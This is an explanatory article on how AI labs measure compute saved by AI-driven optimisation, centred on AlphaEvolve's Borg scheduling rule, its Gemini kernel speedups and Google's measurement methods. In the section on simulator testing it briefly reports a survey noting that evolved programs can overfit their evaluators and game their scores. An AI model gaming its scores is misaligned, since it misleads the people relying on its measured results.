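# Measuring how much compute an AI lab saves through automated optimisation of its own training and infrastructure

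## What a lab means by saving compute

AI labs run their models on very large numbers of machines, and some labs now use those models to find ways of getting more work out of the same machines. An AI system proposes a change to code or a setting, a test measures whether the change reduces the processing capacity the work needs, and the lab keeps the change if it does. This is usually called automated optimisation. The processing capacity it saves is called compute, and is counted in machine time, chip-hours, processor cores or money.

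The best-known result comes from AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 that uses Google's Gemini language models to write and improve programs. One of those programs was a rule for assigning data-centre jobs to machines. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had by then been in production for over a year and "continuously recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute resources".

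Figures like this interest people with no stake in Google's costs because a saving found by an AI system is a small, measured piece of AI research done by AI. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that finding efficiency gains is part of a research engineer's job at an AI company. Measured examples of AI doing this work are scarce, and outsiders who want to know how far AI research has been automated depend almost entirely on what Toner and colleagues call "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

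It is less clear what the 0.7% is a percentage of. Google Cloud, which offers AlphaEvolve to other businesses, writes "global compute resources". In the technical white paper, also titled *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) write "fleet-wide compute resources", where the fleet is all the machines in Google's data centres. They add that the recovered resources would otherwise have been stranded, meaning that no job could use them because another resource on the same machine had run out. For example, if a machine's memory is full while half its processor cores are idle, those cores are stranded. The 0.7% is therefore stranded capacity put back to use, apparently as a share of all Google's computing capacity.

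The scheduling rule weighs both processor cores and memory, but Novikov and colleagues do not say whether the 0.7% counts cores, memory or a blend of the two, or whether the total includes specialised AI chips. The figure probably refers to general data-centre capacity, including the machines behind search and email, so quoting it as 0.7% of the compute that trains Gemini would be misleading.

### Where the compute goes

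Google's ordinary services and its AI work make quite different demands on machines. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Google's own AI chips (TPUs), describes conventional data centres as running search, email, social networks and video streaming on general-purpose processors. A machine-learning fleet trains models, answers users' requests in real time, and runs models over large batches of data with no user waiting.

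Google's AI chips are also shared among several users. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Google held the processing power of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, with perhaps 3.4 million of these H100-equivalents in operation. About half of the company's machine-learning compute that year went to Google Cloud, which rents chips to outside customers and also serves Gemini to businesses. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's share at 46%, including its part of the Cloud half, with a range of 32% to 67% that it says involves a good deal of guesswork. Outside customers and Google's other products, such as advertising, used the rest. A percentage saving for "the lab" therefore applies to roughly half of Google's working AI chips, and those chips are only part of the company's fleet.

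Inside a lab, compute goes either to research and development or to serving users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the run that produces a released model took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, which is also Chinese. The rest went to experiments, generating synthetic training data and models that were never released. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars, but they all suggest that using less compute for the final run saves on only a small part of what a lab does.

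Labs spend so much on compute that even small percentage savings are worth a lot of money. Alphabet, Google's parent, had capital expenditure of $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Not all of that buys computers, but 0.7% of it is about $360 million. OpenAI has committed to spend roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, so each percentage point is worth about half a billion dollars. Once someone has written a better rule, copying it to another machine costs almost nothing. Novikov and colleagues say they work on infrastructure because its components run repeatedly over a long time, which makes any improvement valuable.

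### The propose-and-test loop

Before the search starts, an engineer supplies a working program, marks the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator. The evaluator is a function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. The starting program can be crude, but for data-centre scheduling it was the rule Google already had in production.

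From there the loop runs by itself. The system draws some earlier programs and their scores from a database and places them in a prompt that asks for an improvement. A Gemini model replies with an edit, usually a passage to find and its replacement. In the version that Novikov and colleagues describe, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied many ideas, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplied better ones. The system applies the edit, runs the evaluator on the result, and stores the new program with its score. Later prompts draw on the programs that score well. The database also preserves some variety, so that the search does not try only small variations of one idea.

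Most candidate programs are bad, and the engineer can reduce the compute used to reject them by ordering the tests from easy to hard, so that a program reaches the compute-heavy tests only after passing the earlier ones. Even so, evaluating one candidate can take on the order of 100 hours of machine time, and a search can use thousands of model outputs. A full account would subtract the compute used by the search from the saving.

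Novikov and colleagues tested whether evolutionary search does better than asking a good model the same question thousands of times. They gave the model the same initial program every time instead of its own best earlier work, and results were clearly worse on both problems they tried, a search for faster ways to multiply matrices and a sphere-packing problem. Neither is an infrastructure task, so this is only indirect evidence about schedulers.

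All of this depends on a machine being able to grade the results. Novikov and colleagues state that tasks needing manual experiments are outside the system's scope. Infrastructure suits the method because a computer can measure running time or wasted memory, and because the evaluator rejects the language models' mistakes before an engineer has to read them. There is no comparable score for choosing which line of research to pursue.

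The evaluator is also the weak point, because the search pushes up whatever number it returns, and that number is only a proxy for the lab's costs. OpenAI's engineers seem aware of this problem. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes a looser version of the loop, in which the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model helped tune the software that serves its models. The final step is to verify that changes improve "the whole system rather than an isolated benchmark".

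### A saving and its total

A percentage saving has a simple form:

saving = (baseline cost − new cost, for the same work) ÷ stated total

The baseline is the version in use before the change. The phrase "the same work" prevents a lab from counting a smaller model, or fewer requests, as an efficiency gain. The lab chooses which total to divide the saving by, and a reader who overlooks which one it used can be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

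A kernel is a small program that carries out one heavy operation, such as multiplying matrices, on an AI chip. Suppose one matrix multiplication kernel accounts for $10 million of the cost of a lab's latest training run, and an AI system finds a version that does the same multiplications for $8 million. The lab can report this $2 million saving in at least four ways.

| Total chosen | Size of the total | The $2 million as a share |
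|---|---|---|
| The kernel | $10 million | 20% |
| The training run | $100 million | 2% |
| All AI chips, for a year | $2 billion | 0.1% |
| The whole fleet, for a year | $4 billion | 0.05% |

Every row is correct. Each percentage is the one in the row before multiplied by the smaller thing's share of the larger. The kernel accounts for a tenth of the training run, so a 20% saving on the kernel is a 2% saving on the run. A smaller percentage can also be a larger saving. A scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of this lab's fleet would free $28 million of capacity, fourteen times as much as the 20% saving on the kernel.

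Real savings also shrink as a percentage when they are measured against a larger total. AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel used in training Gemini by 23% on average, and Novikov and colleagues report that this cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. If the 1% applied only to final training runs, and Google divided its research compute in the proportions Denain and Wu found at OpenAI, the saving would be about 0.1% of research compute and a smaller share of all the compute the lab uses. These shares would be higher if the kernel also sped up experiments.

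Some published percentages cannot be converted into a share of compute on their own. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report one year on, credits the system with a 20% cut in "write amplification" (the ratio of data written to storage to data in the original request) in Spanner, a Google database. The report also mentions compiler ideas that reduced the storage footprint of software by nearly 9%. Both improvements may be valuable, but to convert them one would need to know how much of the fleet's work consists of those writes or that storage. The report gives no new fleet-wide percentage to compare with the 0.7%.

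Google does have stricter bookkeeping for its AI chips. Wongpanich and colleagues measure the efficiency of the TPU fleet as the product of three fractions:

- Scheduling goodput: the chip-time during which jobs hold all the chips they need, divided by the fleet's total chip-time.
- Runtime goodput: the chip-time that produced saved progress, divided by the chip-time that jobs held.
- Program goodput: the time a computation would take at the chips' theoretical peak, divided by the time it actually took.

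Multiplying the three goodput measures together guards against mistaking a faster kernel for a saving in compute. Suppose a job is limited by how fast a CPU can feed data to the chip. A faster kernel raises program goodput, but the chip then spends longer waiting for data, which lowers runtime goodput enough to cancel the gain. The product stays the same because the fleet has saved no compute.

### Recovered capacity, shorter training and cheaper serving

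Google's 0.7% is recovered capacity. Google DeepMind says the company can complete more tasks on the same computational footprint. Google's bills don't go down, so counting the gain as a saving means imagining the old set of jobs running on fewer machines. In practice, Google benefits by delaying purchases or by running work that would otherwise have waited in a queue. If no jobs were waiting, the recovered capacity would be worth very little.

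When training is shorter, the lab gets the same model for less machine time, as with the 1% cut in Gemini's training time. This saving is best measured in chip-hours per run. Chip-hours don't measure the benefit of having the model sooner, which researchers may value more than the money saved.

Savings on serving should be measured per unit of output, because users decide how much output there is. A lab can halve the cost of each answer and still see its total bill rise if usage grows enough. OpenAI reports that kernels rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol, together with the model's broader kernel work, cut end-to-end serving costs by 20%. It also reports that Sol raised token-generation efficiency by more than 15% by improving its own draft model, a small model that predicts the next few tokens (word fragments) for the large one to check. These two percentages can't be added together, because the first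 is a fall in the cost of serving as a whole and the second is a rise in output from one stage of it. If "efficiency" means tokens per unit of compute, a 15% rise amounts to about 13% less compute per token at that stage.

Prices are a different measure. The day after publishing those figures, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model in that family, by 80% and the price of the mid-range Terra by 20%. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) presents the cuts as efficiency gains passed on to customers, which is surely true in part. But a price also depends on the margin a company wants and on what its rivals charge, so the size of a price cut doesn't show how much compute was saved.

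### A gain in level and a gain every year

The word "continuously" in Google's statement means that the saving persists, not that it keeps growing. On a fleet of 1,000 identical machines, a rule that recovers 0.7% yields seven machines' worth of capacity in its first year and the same amount in its second. The total machine-hours saved increase for as long as the rule is in use, but the rate stays at 0.7%.

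A single 0.7% improvement leaves the fleet 0.7% more productive, however long it stays in use. Gaining another 0.7% each year would require a new improvement each year, and ten of these would make the fleet about 7% more productive. Google has published nothing to suggest that it finds a new scheduling improvement every year. Its scheduling rule was already more than a year old when the company announced it. Adding another 0.7% for each year that Google repeats the figure counts the same discovery several times.

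A fixed percentage saving grows in absolute terms as the fleet grows. OpenAI's compute went from 0.6 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2024 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to company figures reported by Epoch AI. A 0.7% saving on that fleet would have saved about 4 megawatts at the start of 2025 and 13 at the end, without any new discovery.

The amount of compute saved by a one-time improvement may also change over time. Novikov and colleagues describe the scheduling rule as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity, both of which change. Wongpanich and colleagues found that the mix of job sizes on Google's TPU fleet can shift dramatically within one year. A rule fitted to the jobs of 2024 might recover less compute from the jobs of 2026, or conceivably more. Once the rule it replaced has stopped running, it is hard to know how much compute that earlier rule would have wasted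 on the 2026 jobs.

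## Data centre scheduling: how Google arrived at 0.7%

The 0.7% comes from a small change to Borg, the software that decides which machine in a Google data centre runs which job. Borg manages machines in groups called cells. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) reported that a typical cell had about 10,000 machines, with different processors and amounts of memory, and that most cells served thousands of users. Most machines run two kinds of work at once. Services such as Gmail and web search run indefinitely and have to answer within a fraction of a second, while batch jobs take from a few seconds to a few days and can wait.

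### The packing problem

Each job requests an amount of CPU and memory, which users can specify to the thousandth of a core and the byte. Verma and colleagues found that few request sizes were popular and that the CPU a job requests has little relation to the memory it requests. Jobs therefore request almost every combination of the two, while each machine has a fixed amount of both.

Suppose a machine has 32 cores and 128 GB of memory, and the scheduler gives it four jobs that each need 8 cores and 8 GB. The cores are now full, and the remaining 96 GB of memory is stranded because any further job would need some CPU. The scheduler could have filled the machine exactly by combining two of those jobs with two that each need 8 cores and 56 GB.

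Computer scientists call this bin packing. Novikov and colleagues model Google's version with two variables, CPU and memory. Each machine is a bin with a fixed capacity for each, and a job fits only if the machine has enough of both free. Finding the best packing is hard even with one variable and a complete list of items. Verma, Korupolu and Wilkes explain in *Evaluating job packing in warehouse-scale computing* that Google's schedulers don't know which jobs will arrive next or, usually, how long a job will run, and that they can rarely move a job once it has started. So Borg uses a heuristic, a quick rule that scores each candidate machine.

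Google had worked on that rule for years before AlphaEvolve. The Borg paper describes an early version that spread jobs across all the machines. This left room for sudden spikes in load, but it broke the free capacity into pieces too small for large jobs. The opposite policy, called best fit, fills each machine as tightly as possible. This keeps some machines empty for large jobs, but it hurts any job whose owner underestimated its needs. By 2015 Borg used a hybrid of the two that was designed to reduce stranded resources and packed Google's jobs about 3–5% more efficiently than best fit. Google has not said how the rule changed between 2015 and AlphaEvolve's search, but the 0.7% is an improvement on the version in production by then, which was probably well tuned.

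### The rule AlphaEvolve found

Novikov and colleagues published the rule, and it is only a few lines long. Let c be the CPU the job needs divided by the CPU free on the machine, and m the memory the job needs divided by the memory free on the machine. Then

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Borg assigns the job to the machine with the highest score, which here means the one closest to zero, although other objectives also affect the choice.

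The last two terms measure how well the job's shape matches the free space. Their sum is smallest, at 2, when c and m are equal, and grows as the ratio between them moves away from 1. If one is four times the other, the sum is 4.25. When c equals m, the job takes the same fraction of the free CPU as of the free memory, so the ratio of free CPU to free memory stays the same. The first two terms, c + m, favour machines on which the job would use only a small part of the free capacity.

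Take a job that needs 2 CPUs and 8 GB, and four machines that could run it.

| Free on the machine | c | m | Score | Free afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 CPUs, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 | 2 CPUs, 8 GB |
| 2.5 CPUs, 32 GB | 0.8 | 0.25 | −4.56 | 0.5 CPU, 24 GB |
| 2 CPUs, 8 GB | 1 | 1 | −4 | nothing |
| 16 CPUs, 64 GB | 0.125 | 0.125 | −2.25 | 14 CPUs, 56 GB |

The machine with 4 CPUs free is a better choice than the one with 2.5 because, after taking the job, it still has room for another just like it. The second machine would be left with 24 GB of memory and half a CPU, so most of that memory would be stranded unless a job arrived that needed a lot of memory and very little CPU.

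The other two rows are more surprising. A perfect fit strands no resources, yet it scores −4, below the machine that the job would only half fill, and the machine with the most room scores best. So among machines with the right proportions, the rule spreads jobs out, which is closer to Borg's original policy than to best fit. Novikov and colleagues don't explain why this wastes less. Perhaps exact fits are too rare to matter and a machine with plenty of balanced space can accept more kinds of job later, or perhaps Borg's other objectives counteract the spreading. The evidence for the rule is that it beat the old one on Google's jobs and machines, and another company with different jobs might find that it does worse.

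The scoring rule can only re-rank machines that Borg has already judged able to run the job. Borg first checks feasibility by looking for machines that meet the job's constraints, such as a particular type of processor, and have enough capacity, including capacity it could take back from lower-priority jobs. A bad rule could still strand more capacity, so that jobs wait longer or Borg evicts more low-priority work.

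This made it fairly safe to let code written by an AI system influence placement across the whole fleet. It also limits what the code can achieve, because the rule can only choose among the machines Borg passes to it. In 2015 those didn't include every feasible machine, because Borg saved time by examining machines in random order and stopping once it had found enough feasible ones to score.

### From the simulator to the fleet

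Testing large numbers of new schedulers on live machines would have been reckless, so Novikov and colleagues scored the candidates in a simulator of Google's data centres, using historical snapshots of jobs and capacity. Unlike a live test, a simulation allows two scheduling rules to be compared on the same jobs and machines, so any difference in the results must come from the rules.

How far to trust the result depends on how closely the simulator matches real clusters. Novikov and colleagues say little about theirs, but Google has built detailed ones. The Borg paper describes Fauxmaster, which runs the complete production code of Borg's central controller and simulates only the machines beneath it. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025), a Google paper on forecasting how efficiently its clusters run, mentions a "digital twin" of Borg for testing changes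 against past data. Google Research describes this twin as replicating the state of real clusters.

Even a faithful simulator usually simplifies how jobs arrive over time. In the job-packing paper, Verma and colleagues pack all the jobs present at a single moment, because replaying a stream of arrivals is slow. Replaying four hours of activity in a medium-sized cluster took them more than an hour. There is a strong reason to take the same shortcut in a search that has to score thousands of candidates. A real scheduler, however, places jobs one after another, and its earlier placements limit where later jobs can go.

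Google then tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not seen. A search through thousands of rules is likely to find a few that happen to suit the quirks of particular snapshots. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey of this kind of work, warns that evolved policies can overfit their evaluator, and that several studies report programs gaming their scores. AlphaEvolve's rule seems less prone to overfitting than most, because its four terms and lack of fitted constants leave little room for memorisation. Testing on unseen workloads would not reveal a fault in the simulator, though, because the same simulator presumably graded both sets. If it wrongly assumed, say, that jobs use all the memory they request, the error would affect every snapshot.

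Google then rolled out the rule to the entire fleet. Novikov and colleagues write that measurements after deployment "confirmed the simulator results" and showed an average recovery of 0.7%. Among the scheduling studies that *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* compares, only AlphaEvolve reports deployment in production, and daily use across Google's data centres is a much harder test of a rule than a simulator.

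It is unclear how Google made the measurement. It may have compared stranded capacity before and after the rollout, or it may have taken new snapshots of the live fleet, simulated what the old rule would have done with the same jobs, and reported the difference. The first method uses real outcomes but doesn't separate the effect of the rule from everything else that changed. The second controls for changes in the jobs but relies on the simulator for half of the comparison, so it would be a weaker confirmation of the simulator's own results.

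In a before-and-after comparison, other changes can look like the effect of the rollout. Suppose 10% of capacity was stranded in the month before the rollout and 9.3% in the month after. If a large service that used a lot of memory shrank in between, or new machines arrived with more memory per core than the old ones, the stranded share would have changed anyway. Google's own efficiency metric, millions of instructions executed per second per unit of computing resource, has the same problem. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* lists many factors that can change it, including hardware type, the mix of jobs, the time of measurement and the settings of the packing algorithm, so a rise after a rollout could come from any of these.

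One remedy is to switch back to the old setting. The Borg paper reports a four-week test in a live cell of how aggressively Borg should reuse capacity that jobs have requested but are not using. The cell ran for a week each on the normal, aggressive and medium settings, then returned to normal for the final week. If the last week looks like the first, a gradual change in the workload is unlikely to explain the differences in between. A holdback, meaning a part of the fleet left on the old rule, would serve the same purpose. Novikov and colleagues mention neither a switch back nor a holdback.

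### What Google has not published

The 0.7% has no error range. The published account is compatible with an uncertainty of 0.1 percentage points, which would make the recovery a solid finding, or of 0.6, which would mean it could be close to nothing. It's also unclear whether "on average" means over time, over cells or both, and the figure for a single cell might be far from the average. Novikov and colleagues don't give the simulator's prediction, so a reader can't judge how closely the live measurement agreed with it.

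Google doesn't say how it combined CPU and memory, and the method could change the result considerably. If, for example, the rule recovered 1.2% of the fleet's CPU and 0.2% of its memory, a plain average would give 0.7%. If processors made up 70% of the combined cost of the two resources, an average weighted by cost would give 0.9%. A company that reported only CPU could say 1.2%, and if memory were the scarce resource, the extra work that fits might be closer to 0.2%. All four figures are defensible for the same rule, and the largest is six times the smallest.

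The meaning of the 0.7% also depends on whether the total includes AI chips. The rule's only inputs are CPU and memory, so it probably wouldn't recover much time on AI chips, where jobs are mostly held up waiting for enough free chips. If AI chips made up half of the total and the rule recovered nothing on them, it would have to recover 1.4% of everything else to produce 0.7% overall.

No newer public fleet-wide figure has replaced the 0.7%, which dates from May 2025 or earlier. In December 2025, the product announcement *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) repeated it without a date or a new measurement. The figure is missing from Novikov and colleagues' progress report of May 2026 and from *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026). Companies like to lead with new results, so these omissions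 don't mean that the gain has disappeared.

The scheduling rule was already over a year old when the AlphaEvolve white paper came out in May 2025, and the paper credits the rule to an "early version" of the system. Google released Gemini 2.0, the model family that the paper describes, in December 2024. Earlier models almost certainly wrote the rule, so the 0.7% is poor evidence of what current models could find.

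### Counting the machines a workload needs

Google's engineers have published careful methods for measuring this kind of gain, which give some idea of what a fuller account might contain.

In the job-packing paper, Verma and colleagues reject the obvious measure, utilisation, which is the share of capacity allocated to jobs. One cluster they studied had allocated 68% of its CPU and 48% of its memory to high-priority work. Two schedulers that both placed every job would produce the same percentages, even if one scattered the free space badly.

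A better measure counts how many extra jobs of a standard size would fit into the gaps. With jobs a twentieth of the size of a typical machine, the same cluster could fill up to 80% of its CPU and 62% of its memory, and the rest was lost to stranding and gaps that were too small. Larger standard jobs left more capacity unusable. How much of a fleet's capacity counts as stranded therefore depends partly on the job size chosen for the measurement.

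For fine comparisons between schedulers the engineers favoured a test called compaction, which keeps the jobs fixed and looks for the smallest set of machines that can hold them:

1. Load a snapshot of a real cluster, with all its machines and jobs, into the simulator.
2. Put the machines in random order, switch off the second half, and pack every job again from scratch onto those that remain.
3. If the jobs fit, try fewer machines. If they don't, try more. Halve the search range each time until it closes on the smallest number that works.
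4. Repeat with a new random order, eleven times in all, and report the 90th percentile, a number of machines that was enough in about nine trials out of ten.

Compaction counts machines, so it avoids having to weigh CPU against memory. A 0.7% gain on this measure would mean that the jobs of a 10,000-machine cell fit on about 70 fewer machines. Google wouldn't remove them, because it keeps spare room in its cells for growth, failures and load spikes.

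The test's result depends heavily on what share of tasks (the individual pieces of a job) can go without a machine. The engineers allow a small share to do so because a few jobs are so hard to place that they can stop the process early. In the cluster described above, the jobs needed 92% of the machines when every task had to have a place, 82% when 0.4% of tasks could go without one, and about 80% when 1% could. Using the same setting for the old and new rules would cancel much of this effect, but because the setting can change the result by ten percentage points, anyone publishing a difference of 0.7% would need to show that it holds at other settings.

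The results also vary between clusters. The job-packing paper compares several orders in which a scheduler might pack jobs. In one cluster, packing jobs in order of arrival needed 60% of the machines, while packing the largest first, by CPU and memory together, needed 68%. In another, packing the largest first needed 43% and packing in order of arrival needed 55%. Since the better order can differ between clusters, a fleet-wide average of 0.7% may well include clusters where AlphaEvolve's rule makes no difference or does slightly worse than the old one.

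The Borg paper applies compaction to 15 cells and shows the full range of the trials as error bars. Verma and colleagues found that running high-priority and low-priority work in separate cells would take 20–30% more machines in the median cell. Rounding each request up to the next power of two would take 30–50% more. Google had avoided both kinds of waste long before AlphaEvolve existed, and the extra 0.7% is a small saving by comparison.

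All of this took place in simulation. Verma and colleagues write that they couldn't run these tests on live production cells. Even the simulations took a lot of compute, at one point using 200,000 processor cores.

### Detecting a small change on live machines

A live test has to detect a small effect among large natural differences. For another part of the Borg paper, the engineers sampled about 12,000 tasks over a week and measured how many processor cycles each needed per instruction (fewer is faster). The average was 1.58 in cells shared by many users and 1.53 in dedicated cells, a gap of about 3%, while the standard deviation in the shared cells was 0.35, or 22% of the average.

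A standard formula gives the number of tasks needed on each side of such a comparison:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (spread ÷ difference)²

The constants correspond to the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With a spread of 22% and a difference of 0.7%, n comes to about 15,500 tasks. Google can manage that many, so random noise alone doesn't justify leaving out an error range. Shifts in the workload are a bigger problem, because they affect thousands of tasks at once and a larger sample doesn't average them away.

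Google's WSMeter method, which deals with both problems, is designed to measure the performance of a whole data centre while it does its normal work (Lee, Kim and colleagues, *WSMeter*, 2018). According to The Morning Paper's summary, *WSMeter* (2018), the method combines the performance of each job, usually measured in instructions per cycle, into a single number, weighting each job by the CPU it is allowed to use. A relatively small number of jobs, such as databases and caches, use much of the CPU across Google's data centres, so the method samples from those and calculates how many copies of each to observe. To test a change, Google applies it to a group of machines and measures the same jobs there.

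Lee and colleagues detected a 7% improvement using 0.9% of the machines, and a 1% improvement using 6.6% of them. The Morning Paper identifies the changes as a processor upgrade and a new power-management policy. It also reports that simpler statistical comparisons needed more than four times the resources and sometimes missed subtle differences. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting a 0.7% improvement would take about twice the sample of a 1% improvement, or roughly 13% of the machines if the noise were similar. Google therefore had a method that could detect gains nearly as small as 0.7% in live data centres seven years before the AlphaEvolve announcement.

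WSMeter would have needed some adapting for a scheduling rule. A new processor can go into one machine at a time, but a scheduling rule chooses among all the machines in a cell, so the natural comparison is between cells, and Google has far fewer cells than machines. Verma and colleagues found that smaller cells pack jobs less efficiently, so splitting a cell in two and running one rule in each half would itself waste capacity. WSMeter also measures how fast jobs run, while the scheduling rule is meant to fit more jobs in.

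One of the WSMeter cases shows why live measurement is worth the effort. A cloud customer wanted to test a set of compiler and software improvements on two services, each with more than 1,500 running copies. The changes improved performance by 11% when tested in isolation, but by only about 6.6% on live machines shared with other work. Google's statement that live measurements confirmed its simulator is therefore the most valuable part of the evidence for the 0.7%, but unfortunately it includes no numbers.

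Jobs that share a machine slow one another down, so recovered capacity is worth a little less than it seems. The Borg paper found that when a machine's CPU use rose by 10%, its tasks needed less than 2% more cycles per instruction. As a rough estimate, if that relationship holds for small changes, filling an extra 0.7% of capacity would slow the other jobs by less than 0.14%, cancelling at most a fifth of the gain. Google doesn't say whether it adjusted the 0.7% for this slowdown.

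## Faster kernels and shorter training runs

A kernel is easier to test than a scheduling rule because an engineer can time the new and old versions on a real chip with the same inputs, instead of relying on a simulator. It is harder to work out how much compute the lab saves, given everything else the chip runs, and to choose an old version strong enough to make the comparison meaningful.

### How AlphaEvolve sped up a Gemini kernel

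This kernel multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. Each number in the result combines a whole row of one matrix with a whole column of the other. AI chips can usually do this arithmetic faster than they can fetch the numbers from main memory. Kernels therefore use tiling, dividing the multiplication into blocks that fit in small, fast on-chip memory and using each number many times before fetching more.

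Multiplying two matrices with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns each produces 16 million entries. Each entry depends on 8,000 input numbers, so fetching them separately for every entry would take 128 billion reads. If the kernel computes the result in tiles of 100 by 100 entries, each tile needs only 100 rows and 100 columns of input, or 800,000 numbers. The 1,600 tiles together take 1.28 billion reads, a hundredth as many.

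Larger tiles reduce the reads further but take up more on-chip memory and may not divide the matrix evenly. With tiles of 768 by 768, the kernel would need six along each side, enough to cover 4,608 rows and columns. If the chip processed every tile at full size, it would do a third more arithmetic than necessary. The best size also depends on the compiler, the memory neighbouring operations need, and any extra steps engineers have merged into the kernel.

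Autotuning software can try many tile sizes and keep the fastest, but it must run again whenever a researcher changes the shape of a matrix. The alternative is a heuristic that picks a tile size for any shape. Novikov and colleagues describe such heuristics as very laborious to write by hand. Google's experts had already written one, and AlphaEvolve's task was to improve it.

The team collected realistic input shapes from people who used the kernel. Half of the shapes guided the search, and the other half tested whether the result worked more generally. AlphaEvolve proposed new heuristics, and the evaluator timed each one on real TPUs. A heuristic can change how the kernel divides the work but not the mathematics, so a bad candidate is slow rather than wrong. The best one made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' version and cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. Google put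 it into production. (The search also took days, where engineers would have needed months.)

Testing on separate shapes guards against overfitting, but it is weaker evidence about future models, because both halves came from the same users. Novikov and colleagues don't say whether the 23% comes from the test half alone, or whether the average gives more weight to the shapes that take up most of the training time. Suppose the kernel spent 90% of its time on large matrices and the rest on small ones, and became 10% faster on the large ones and 36% faster on the small ones. The plain average of the two speedups would be 23%, but the kernel as a whole would be about 12% faster.

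### From 23% to 1%

The link between a faster part and a shorter run is simple:

whole-run saving = the part's share of the time × the fraction of the part's time removed

This is a form of Amdahl's law, which implies that improving one part can never save more than that part's share of the time.

We can estimate the kernel's share of training time from the published figures. If "23% faster" means that the new runtime is the old one divided by 1.23, the heuristic cut the kernel's time by 18.7%. A 1% saving on the whole run then puts the kernel's share at about 5.3% (1 ÷ 18.7). If "23% faster" means 23% less runtime, the share was about 4.3% (1 ÷ 23). Rounding adds more uncertainty than the wording does, because a published 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which on the first reading puts the share between 2.7% and 8%.

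If this matrix multiplication kernel accounted for around 5% of training time, even a version that took no time at all would have shortened training by only about 5%. That share is surprisingly small, since matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in training a language model. Presumably most of Gemini's multiplications go through other kernels or compiler-generated code.

It's also unclear whether Google timed whole training runs. Novikov and colleagues call the 1% a "corresponding" reduction, so they may have calculated it with the formula above. The formula assumes that every second saved in the kernel shortens the run by a second, which isn't true if the chip spends that second waiting for data from other chips.

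*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for both a single step and the whole operation it belongs to. The paper describes using AlphaEvolve to speed up calculations on data that stays encrypted throughout. One operation took 10 milliseconds, of which a single step took 9.4. AlphaEvolve cut that step to 3.5 milliseconds. If the other steps took the same time as before, the new total should be 4.1 milliseconds, and the published total is 4. The whole operation sped up by almost the same factor as the step because the step had taken 94% of the time.

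Gorantala and colleagues warn that in their field, speeding up individual parts often doesn't speed up the whole by as much, because moving data becomes the bottleneck. They therefore scored each candidate on the entire module's runtime, whereas the Gemini kernel search used the kernel's own runtime.

In their experiment, the search used 100 TPUs for up to 24 hours, or at most 2,400 chip-hours, not counting compute for the language models that proposed the code. If the search for the Gemini kernel used about the same amount, a 1% saving would offset it after 240,000 chip-hours of training, which is one day on 10,000 chips.

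### A faster attention kernel, but no total

Novikov and colleagues also applied AlphaEvolve to FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for attention, the operation that relates each word of a text to the others. They tested one configuration of a transformer model that Google uses at scale to answer requests on GPUs. AlphaEvolve edited code that the compiler had already heavily optimised, and sped up the attention kernel by 32% and the steps just before and after it by 15%. The team compared every change with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

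This is good evidence of a faster kernel, but it doesn't show how much compute Google saves. The saving depends on the share of the model's running time spent on attention and the share of Google's AI chips that run the model. If both percentages are increases in speed, the changes removed 24% of the kernel's time and 13% of the time for the surrounding steps. The table shows the saving for three invented splits of the model's running time, assuming the model uses 5% of Google's AI chips.

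| Attention kernel's share of the model's time | Surrounding steps' share | Saving on the model | Saving on all AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 11% | 0.55% |
| 20% | 5% | 5.5% | 0.28% |
| 5% | 1% | 1.3% | 0.07% |

The same result could therefore save eight times as much compute in one case as in another, even if the 5% assumption is right. That figure may well be too high, because this configuration runs on GPUs and Wongpanich and colleagues describe Google's machine-learning fleet as mostly TPUs. Novikov and colleagues don't say whether Google put the new code into production.

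### Measuring the whole job

A lab can avoid this arithmetic by measuring the whole job. The usual measure for training is model FLOP utilisation, where a FLOP is a single operation such as an addition or multiplication:

utilisation = operations per second that the model needs ÷ operations per second the chips could do at their peak

The numerator of utilisation counts only the arithmetic the model requires, so repeated calculations don't raise utilisation even though they keep the chip busy. If a job runs at 50% utilisation and a better kernel cuts its time by 1%, utilisation rises to about 50.5%.

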